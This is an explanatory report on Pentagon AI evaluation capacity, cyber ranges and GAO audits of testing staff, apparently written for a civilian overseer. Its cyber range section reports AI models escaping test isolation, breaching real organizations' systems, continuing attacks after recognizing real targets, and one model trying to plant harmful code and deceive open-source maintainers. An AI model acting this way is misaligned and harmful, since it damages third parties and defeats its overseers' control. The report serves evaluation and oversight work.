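Two further requirements concerned hostile conditions. The first was that testers could use the harness to simulate poor networks in a controlled, repeatable way, so that two models would face the same interruptions. For example, they might cut a planning tool's connection for 20 seconds in every minute and check whether it indicates that it received only half of a report or summarizes that half without warning. The second was automated red-teaming, in which software sends hostile prompts and known patterns of attack to the model. This would quickly show whether an old weakness had returned in a new version, though people would still have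 to look for new weaknesses.

No award appears to be public. DIU may have chosen a company without announcing it, but a civilian agency shouldn't plan on using the harness until there is evidence that it exists.

### The framework Congress asked for

While the Pentagon was shortening its timetable, Congress was asking it to evaluate AI more systematically. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense authorization act. It requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and documentation rules.

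The law gave the Pentagon until June 1, 2026, to create the team and until June 1, 2027, to finish the framework. The Pentagon then has seven months, until January 1, 2028, to assess all its "major" AI systems. Under the 30-day rule, it could deploy more than a year's worth of new frontier models before the framework for assessing them is due.

To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's own administration, and be connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Systems still in research don't count. GenAI.mil, with more than a million users, easily meets the user threshold. But a targeting tool with 300 users would be exempt from the requirement even if its mistakes could kill people.

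The team's membership also limits its independence. The head of CDAO, an office whose job is to speed up adoption, leads the team, and under the law its purpose includes the "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of models. Its members include the undersecretary whose office houses the waiver board. The law doesn't name the director of operational testing as a member, though the secretary can add other offices. The secretary must brief the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of each step, but the section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish anything.

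Still, the assessments are now a statutory duty, so the waiver board can't cancel them. The law also directs the team to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments to meet the Pentagon's requirements, so a CAISI test could save the Pentagon from repeating the work. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to share its own assessments with civilian agencies. If the Pentagon comes to rely on CAISI's tests, CAISI's small budget will be a problem for the military too.

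The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing common uses of AI according to their risk, as Lawfare, a legal website, explains. It bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the secretary can waive the ban for evaluation. Pentagon testers could therefore examine Chinese models that anyone in the United States can download, and a civilian overseer needs those models examined too.

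Congress may now want speed too. A House Armed Services Committee draft of next year's act has a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and another on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Has testing kept up?

The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepts that the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers, but criticizes it for not building the capacity to evaluate what it then deployed. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in evaluation. The department relies on tests that vendors provide, which the article calls "rent-a-bench". A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month timetable and made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign an office or any money to it.

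According to the article, Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for finding targets, identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. There is no newer public figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap has closed. Maven's object recognition is a different technology from a chatbot, and these figures don't describe current frontier models. But the lack of newer figures suggests how little outsiders can learn about an AI system, even after the military has come to depend on it.

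The public record fits the article's argument better than it fits the possibility that the Pentagon tested its models thoroughly and kept the results secret, though an opinion article can't rule that out. The Pentagon asked for a harness two months after the strategy imposed the deadline that the harness would help it meet. The legal deadline for a common framework is still eight months away. CDAO's assurance office also lost staff after it began writing clearer test processes in the spring.

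The article also questions whether the 30-day rule will speed up deployment in any useful way. If soldiers don't know how a model fails, they may stop trusting it and work around it, leaving the Pentagon with a tool that nobody uses. The department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The delay shows that removing barriers wasn't enough to meet the timetable, though it doesn't prove that weak testing was the cause.

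### What a civilian agency could reuse

The harness would be the most valuable thing to borrow, because most of it has nothing to do with war. A civilian agency could take the unclassified version and replace the military tests with its own, such as tests for dangerous medical advice or help with cyberattacks. It could also set the monitoring system to rerun those tests whenever a developer changed a released model. The agency would need the right to copy the software, which depends on an unpublished contract, and it would need developers to connect their models before release.

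The comparison between people, AI and the two together also transfers well if the agency changes the mission. A buyer hopes the team will do better than the person alone, but the same improvement measures the danger for an overseer who has recruited people to play the criminal gang. If 3 of 20 amateurs can break into the replica power station without the model and 9 of another 20 can with it, the model has raised the success rate from 15 to 45 percent. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 even if the model made no difference, so the agency would want to test more people before drawing a firm conclusion.

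The military test sets are much less useful to civilian overseers. Many will be secret, and a good score on planning a supply convoy is little evidence of what the public can do with a model. The tests on simulated poor networks also matter mostly to a buyer, since a criminal with a good connection doesn't have that problem. The method for writing the tests is worth copying, especially the steps for turning a mission into measurable tasks.

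Civilian agencies that buy AI could use the toolkit almost as it is. A benefits office choosing a chatbot for applicants faces most of the same decisions as the Army's contracting office. An overseer could instead use it to have a developer list the risks, tests and acceptable failure rates before testing begins, and then repeat some of the tests herself. She shouldn't adopt the buyer's acceptable failure rates, though, because an attacker can keep trying until the system fails.

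CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program already publishes free, open-source tools and frameworks for testing AI, so a civilian agency could start with those while it waits for news of the harness. With either, it could record every step of a model's attack on the power station, but it would still need a replica of the station and a sealed network to contain the attack.

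## Cyber ranges and secure facilities for testing dangerous capabilities

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or simulated computers where people can attack and defend systems without affecting anyone else's. The Pentagon has a large one, but there appears to be no public evidence that anyone has tested a frontier model on it. A civilian institute in Britain ran the hardest publicly documented range tests of frontier models.

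### A trial from start to finish

The agency's engineers might build the environment by setting up 20 computers as a small power company, with office email, a file server, a control room and the devices that open circuit breakers. They would add simulated employees who log in and send messages. *National Cyber Range Overview*, a paper on the Pentagon's range, calls realism in an isolated network "a special challenge", because testers have to reproduce the scale and variety of real networks in enough detail for realistic attacks.

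The model works from a computer inside the range, issuing commands and using the results to choose the next ones. Testers give it a goal, such as opening one circuit breaker, and a list of permitted targets. The network should block commands to any other address, regardless of how the model interprets the rules. Software records every command, and someone must be able to stop the test while it is running.

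Testers can score a run by whether the model reached the goal or by how far it got. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones and let a model use up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per run. Partial scores are useful because a model that stops at step 28 is more worrying than one that stops at step 3, although both have failed.

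After each run the engineers restore every computer from a saved copy. Otherwise, a password uncovered in one run might still be exposed in the next, and the testers couldn't treat the two runs as independent trials.

### The Pentagon's range

The National Cyber Range Complex grew out of technology that DARPA developed, according to the Georgia Cyber Center's *National Cyber Range*. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office responsible for test facilities, now operates it as several sites joined by a secure network. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists its users as the Pentagon's own testing, training, experimentation and acquisition communities. For example, an office buying a new radio might have testers try to hack it there, and a military cyber unit might rehearse an operation.

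The most specific capacity figure dates from 2016, when the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* put the range's limit at four independent tests at once, each at its own classification level. The highest level available was Top Secret with additional controls for intelligence sources. The range has probably grown since then, but the center's current page gives no newer number.

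Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* describes a site in Florida where engineers can rearrange the network for each test, fill it with simulated traffic and degrade the connections. They also help plan the test, run it and write the report. The site has rooms for secret work, and secure links let people take part from elsewhere. It can also connect real equipment to a simulated network, which would help the agency with the power station, since a real breaker controller may have faults that a software imitation lacks.

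None of these official descriptions mentions a civilian agency as a user. Wikipedia's article *National Cyber Range Complex* refers to "other government and industry users" but doesn't name any. A civilian agency may well have used the range, but the agency with the power station would have no public example to follow.

The lack of public evidence on frontier models might also be due to the Pentagon keeping such tests secret. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program. The agency may use ranges that haven't been publicly described. But without public evidence, a civilian agency can't assume that the Complex is ready to host a frontier model.

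### Tests that reached real organizations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Fortune, 2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs.

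This happened because Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs tests for it, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were actually online, so they mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. In the worst case, they obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

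The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organizations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Spot checks would probably also have missed six runs in 141,006. Testers therefore need software that monitors every run, and preferably a network that makes the mistake impossible.

The models' own judgment was not a reliable safeguard. The oldest of the three recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. The newest stopped when it concluded its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated also removes one of its reasons to be careful, so doing this seems a poor idea unless the testers are certain it is true.

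OpenAI had a similar incident in a test run by Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario. A single mistake at a shared facility can therefore affect several developers. The commentary recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of each test so that they can tell customers months later whether a newly discovered error affected their runs. A civilian agency should ask the operators of any range it borrows to do the same.

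Government testers have the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

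AISI had given these models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they hadn't escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within its scope, but AISI found similar behavior in runs with correct instructions. General security monitoring flagged the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

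The internet connection also made the reset incomplete. One model left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later models found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI could restore its own computers after each run but couldn't undo changes elsewhere on the internet, so the 122 runs weren't fully independent trials.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had limited internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of the work.

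A fully closed network would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, since the models would have had no route to the outside. *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River*, from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes this kind of closed-loop testing at the Complex's Maryland site. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for range owners, because OpenAI had also believed its environment was isolated. A model that found an unknown flaw in the Complex might in principle use its secure links to reach another military test.

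OpenAI has since decided that isolation alone is not enough. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes training its frontier models without live internet access, monitoring them, and continually having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The Pentagon could reasonably run the same escape test on its own range before hosting another organization's model.

### What a civilian institute has built

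The Last Ones is small, with four subnetworks and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

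A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37 times in 100. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had solved before. That result is close to what the agency with the power station wants to know.

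Both ranges lacked defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency, helped review its design. In December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

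GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78 percent. AISI ran every test without internet access, and the models still showed a dangerous ability. That weakens the main argument for giving models a live connection during testing, though a model that fails offline might still succeed online.

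Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the result's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The computers were running automatic protection, but no security team was watching them, and the network was much tidier than a real company's. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

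The range took five months to develop, and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. The runs were cheap, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra according to Help Net Security, which suggests a total of about $7,000 for the 23 successes. An agency that borrowed a finished range might have to replace it within months, so it should care more about borrowing people who can build the next one.

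Ranges don't give testers access to models, either. Reports in the autumn indicated that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions a letter AISI published in September, which said that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

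### Borrowing a military range

Time would be the agency's first difficulty. It is not among the Complex's stated users, so it would probably have to wait behind weapons programs that are. The test itself might also take longer than planned. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so 11 consecutive runs would take about 20 days of the agency's four weeks. Ten copies of the replica would cut that to about four days. The agency's planned limit of eight hours per attempt looks too short for a model working alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so at least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures under that limit.

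Without clearances, the agency's engineers could at most take part in an unclassified test, which would have to leave out what the intelligence services know about real attacks. If cleared staff ran a classified version for them, the engineers couldn't check how it was done.

The range also needs access to the model. One way is to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto computers inside the range. This allows complete isolation, but a developer may hesitate to hand over its most valuable property, and the facility would have to protect the copy and destroy it afterwards. Testing only open models would avoid this problem. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on AISI's cyber tasks, so a range limited to open models would have been about four months behind.

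The other way is to leave the model on the developer's servers and connect the range to them. A relay could pass text between the model and the range and block everything else, while the model's commands run only on the range's computers. The developer would keep the weights, but the range would no longer be fully sealed, and the developer could read the agency's secret attack scenarios unless the two sides found a way to prevent it. An ordinary commercial connection could not be used for classified scenarios.

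The military is still working on the first option for its own purposes. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a task force from Cyber Command and the NSA that is assessing how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. If it succeeds, some frontier models will already be inside secure facilities. But these will mostly be released versions, and the agency needs the one that comes out in four weeks.

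Running a large AI model inside the range also requires many graphics processors. The official descriptions of the Complex mention radios, simulated traffic and real devices but not these processors, though the Complex may have them or could install them. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, built its own environment of graphics processors to test AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. A civilian agency should ask whether the Complex has enough processors before it requests a test date.

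The Energy Department has a civilian facility, the Mjölnir testbed, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities and others can upload an AI model there and measure how easily attackers could manipulate it or extract information from it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. These tests would help a power company choose a model for its control room, but they wouldn't measure whether a model could attack the control room.

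The agency and the Pentagon would also need to agree in advance on who may see the results. If a model found a new way into a power station, the details should stay secret, but the number of attempts and successes, the time allowed and any faults in the setup can usually be made public. AISI published all of these for Zero Energy, including its own configuration error, which helps readers judge the result. If the Pentagon classified the whole report, the agency might be unable to explain to the developer or the public why it objected to a release. The Complex's stated mission includes improving the Pentagon's offensive capabilities, so the agency should also settle whether military users may keep any attack the model develops.

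With only four weeks, the agency would do better to have its own unclassified range ready and borrow the Pentagon's engineers to inspect it. AISI did something similar with the National Cyber Security Centre. Their review didn't prevent the configuration error in Zero Energy, so the inspectors should do more than read the plans. Before the main test, they could physically unplug the outside connection and have an older model look for a way out of the range.

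## Audits of the staff and independence that remain

A civilian agency can borrow engineers from the Pentagon only if the Pentagon has some to spare. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined two offices the agency might ask and found that neither had enough staff for its own work. One was the operational test directorate, and the other was the part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy.

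### From 126 posts to 30

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the directorate to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and gave it seven days to end its contractor support, Military Times reported. The directorate issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, though staffing recovered slightly, to 45 posts, by September.

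GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is based on an audit conducted from January to June 2026. The auditors compared the directorate's staffing records from before and after the order, and interviewed officials in the directorate, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research center that analyzed tests for the directorate and stored its data. The staffing figures come from records that GAO judged reliable enough. Much of the evidence about the effects comes from the remaining staff, who know the work best but also have reason to want their colleagues back.

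Press reports and politicians have put the cut at anything from half to four-fifths, mostly because they count different things.

| Reduction | From | To | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | about 94 | 46 | People on staff, civilian and military |
| 64 percent | 126 | 45 | Authorized civilian posts, after the partial recovery |
| 76 percent | 126 | 30 | Authorized civilian posts, as Hegseth ordered |
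| 76 to 84 percent | about 194 to 294 | 46 | People on staff plus contractors |

The staff and contractor numbers come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts but only about 94 people, probably because some posts were vacant. Greg Zacharias, the directorate's former chief scientist, told the magazine that manpower would fall by 80 percent, which fits the count that includes contractors. A letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the manpower cut at 74 percent, without giving a baseline, and the budget cut at almost 80 percent. The budget figure is close to Hegseth's estimated saving of $300 million a year as a share of the $389 million that the directorate had spent by that point in fiscal 2025, which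 is about 77 percent.

By any of these counts, the directorate lost a far larger share of its staff than the Pentagon as a whole, which eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts, or 10 percent, in 2025 (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). The count that includes contractors is the most informative for a civilian agency that wants to borrow expertise, because contractors did much of the technical analysis.

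### More programs per tester

The directorate's oversight list shrank too, from 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The letter to Hegseth attributes the drop to his order, but GAO found that some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and in some cases the directorate had decided it no longer needed to oversee them. It may have made some of those decisions because it had fewer staff, but the layoffs can't account for the full drop of 92 programs.

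The shorter list of programs didn't make up for the smaller staff. The directorate had about 2.1 programs for each authorized civilian post before the cut and about 3.8 after it, even counting the posts it regained. This is a crude measure, since the posts include administrators and leave out soldiers and contractors. But it is consistent with the accounts of the directorate's "action officers", who each assess particular weapons. They told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that knowledge was now thin in areas such as electronic warfare. For example, an officer who has spent ten years testing ships might have to judge whether a trial of a radar jammer was realistic.

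When work on IDA's contract stopped, the action officers also lost access to test data for about two months. The directorate still had the legal right to see every record, but its staff couldn't use the system that held them. A civilian agency negotiating for a developer's test logs should therefore ask who will store them and what happens if the storage contract ends. Reductions in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs and would also limit how many visitors the directorate could host.

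The auditors worried most about programs that the directorate never sees. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototyping and fielding. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen that coverage. Action officers feared that the military services could use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. Commercial AI changes quickly and is likely to enter the Pentagon by fast routes, so the directorate may be gaining little experience with the products a civilian overseer cares about.

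GAO concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight, and reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It reported no confirmed case, but this is only slightly reassuring because the audit ended 13 months after Hegseth's order, and many weapons tested in that time won't have reached troops yet. Auditors also have difficulty finding faults that no tester recorded.

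### The argument for a smaller office

Hegseth's order described some of the directorate's work as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good equipment. A Pentagon release said the change would also return the directorate to its role as an oversight body and place more trust in the military services. Hegseth described the tradeoff in a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait three extra years for a better radio also face danger during the delay, and testers don't usually include that danger in their reports.

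Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, partly supported this view. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the directorate's scope had expanded over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", because its oversight is burdensome as well as valuable. He also said that Congress regards the directorate as an honest broker and that its contractors had skills he would have liked to use himself.

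Other former officials objected that the services can't replace the directorate. The Air Force has its own operational test center, but William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, doubted that the center has the influence to get a fault fixed. The directorate's reports go to Congress and the press, so program managers take them seriously. Zacharias suspected that the real aim was to rush projects such as Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. "No testers, no failures," he said, but he offered no direct evidence.

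The magazine's example of what testing should prevent, a faulty camera system on the KC-46 refueling aircraft, is weak evidence for either side. The system needed a substantial redesign even though the directorate was fully staffed. A smaller office might have missed more such faults, or the larger one may have been less useful than its defenders think. Nobody in this dispute has published an estimate of how many faults the directorate catches that the services would have missed, so it is hard to say whether $300 million a year was too much. The $300 million is about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027.

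For a civilian agency seeking the directorate's help, the most damaging part of the order may be its focus on statutory functions. Zacharias conceded that the directorate did many things that aren't in the law, including seeking out new testing technologies, which he said the services lack the manpower to do. Advising a civilian agency on frontier models would also be non-statutory work, and an office ordered to drop such work can't easily take on more of it.

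Congress responded in section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to the letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, the secretary must request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and to pay for support from federally funded research centers. Warren and Norcross conclude from GAO's audit that the Pentagon isn't complying. That goes a little far, because section 904 governs the secretary's budget request and the audit mainly documents what the office can do. As quoted in the letter, the section requires a "sufficient" request but sets no minimum number of staff, so a secretary could maintain that funding for 45 posts is sufficient.

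Congress had also wanted the directorate to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act's passage, on how the reorganization affected its testing. The directorate hadn't delivered the report by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations but gave lawmakers several questions to consider, including whether the director has enough authority over staffing and whether the Pentagon should own a repository for its test data. The 1983 statute protected the director from interference with findings but let the secretary remove most of the people who produce them. A legislature designing a civilian testing body could settle both questions when it writes the law.

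### Annual reports behind a login

By July 31, 2026, the directorate had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from them.

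The concern that unclassified facts can add up to a secret is reasonable in principle, and Task Force Lima recommended research on it. But many of these reports had been public for years, and any adversary that wanted them has presumably made copies. Removing them now mostly keeps them from journalists, taxpayers and new readers. Withholding future reports would protect their contents better, but it would leave the public with no regular account of which weapons failed.

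The statute requires only that Congress get an unrestricted version of the reports, which Congress could publish itself, although Military Times describes publishing them online as a legal obligation. Warren and Norcross argue that public release was always the intent, and the directorate's earlier practice supports their argument.

The most recent edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is dated March, although the law sets a January 31 deadline. Carroll Quade signed it as "Director (PTDO)", which means performing the duties of the post without holding it. The President must explain the removal of a confirmed director to Congress, but the Pentagon could presumably replace a stand-in more quietly. The directorate still has its legal right to report bad news to Congress, but that right is less useful when the public can't see the reports and a temporary official signs them.

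### Three people for ten jobs

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is closer to what a civilian agency needs. Its officials told the auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, that its job was to remove policy barriers and to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

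Military Times reported that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts in February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts (45 percent) were unfinished in April. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring. The number of unfinished efforts is a poor guide to how much work remains, because it counts writing a memo the same as building a test tool.

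The auditors also examined the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Pentagon are supposed to solve shared problems. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. It apparently couldn't organize meetings as well, which suggests it could do little for another agency. Four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration would have helped with. The council has resumed meeting, but no charter requires it to, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

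GAO surveyed 10 military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. Six of the 10 officials who answered had identified risks in using their project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes not knowing more understandable. The Pentagon had 378 AI uses in February 2026, and GAO didn't choose a representative sample, so three in ten isn't a reliable estimate for the rest.

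According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, the Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If the Air Force can't see inside the models it pays to use, a civilian agency can't expect to see inside frontier models by borrowing Air Force staff.

The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also shifted. GAO notes that under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI is to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A civilian overseer might want to examine a developer's ban on certain uses, for instance by testing whether the model obeys it, but a military team working under this strategy would have reason to treat the ban as a defect.

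The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. It hadn't acted on either by October 22, but that was only eight days after GAO published them. Older audits give some reason to doubt that it will. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two of CDAO's founding policy documents were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the office opened, which left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the Pentagon. So not all of the division's troubles began with the 2025 cuts.

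### CDAO's reorganizations

The cuts made things worse. In spring 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported an exodus of senior and technical staff, including Bonnie Evangelista, who had been acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance. An anonymous official called the organization "clearly in crisis", while the office said many personnel changes were part of continuous improvement. The named departures were real, and the office hadn't publicly named their replacements, though anonymous officials in a shrinking office may be unusually gloomy.

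CDAO then closed its technology directorate, to which the Pentagon had allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*) that this had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff, but wouldn't explain where the directorate's people, duties and money had gone. Spreading engineers among product teams can work well for building software, but it is riskier for testing because an engineer may have to criticize a teammate's work to the manager they share.

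In August 2025 CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and was placed under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". According to the memo ordering the move, it would speed up delivery and tie research more closely to use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran CDAO's predecessor, thought the rest of the military would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority.

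Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent and freed his staff from running a separate business office. The evidence so far supports him on prominence, since the Pentagon made AI adoption a departmental priority within months. But more prominence doesn't mean more people to test AI, and the division's seven vacancies were still open half a year after the move.

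CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after a presidential order in September made federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that existing operational programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". A source told Vincent that several senior positions were empty, and the Pentagon wouldn't describe the office's current structure.

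Stanley's promise is too general to show that each testing project will survive, but some assurance work has firmer support. The framework for assessing AI models that Congress ordered in section 1533 is a legal duty regardless of the office's name. According to GAO, CDAO's policy branch is running "sandboxes" where several agencies check AI projects against existing Pentagon policy and look for gaps or safety problems. Another branch plans to collect and share lessons from the Responsible AI tools. The January strategy also gave CDAO a project called Ender's Foundry for "AI-enabled simulation and testing", although that description suggests using AI to run simulations more than examining the AI itself. The free testing tools and the assurance toolkit presumably continue too. A civilian agency can copy those without asking for staff time, so they are the safest part of the office's work to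 rely on.

### Is there anyone to lend?

If the agency with the power station borrowed three experienced testers from the operational test directorate for four weeks, 11 or 12 weapons programs would lose their usual overseer for that time, based on the average of 3.8 programs per post. The director would have to defend that to a Congress already asking why the office has so few staff. The directorate might be able to give a few days' advice on a test plan, but anything longer would take time from work the law requires. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had three people in February and cannot spare one.

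The directorate may have had few people who understood frontier models even before the cuts. Its strengths were designing trials, checking that testers ran them properly and judging whether the data supported the conclusions. Those skills would help the agency, but they don't include getting past a language model's safeguards. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI left out generative models. The reorganization then closed the unit that covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which was the most likely to work on such models. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office, and the cyber staff might be useful to the agency with the power station.

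There is no reliable count of the AI specialists among the weapons testers. GAO (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Some of the expertise came from outside the directorate's staff. The directorate paid for help from IDA and MITRE, both federally funded research organizations, and from universities including MIT.

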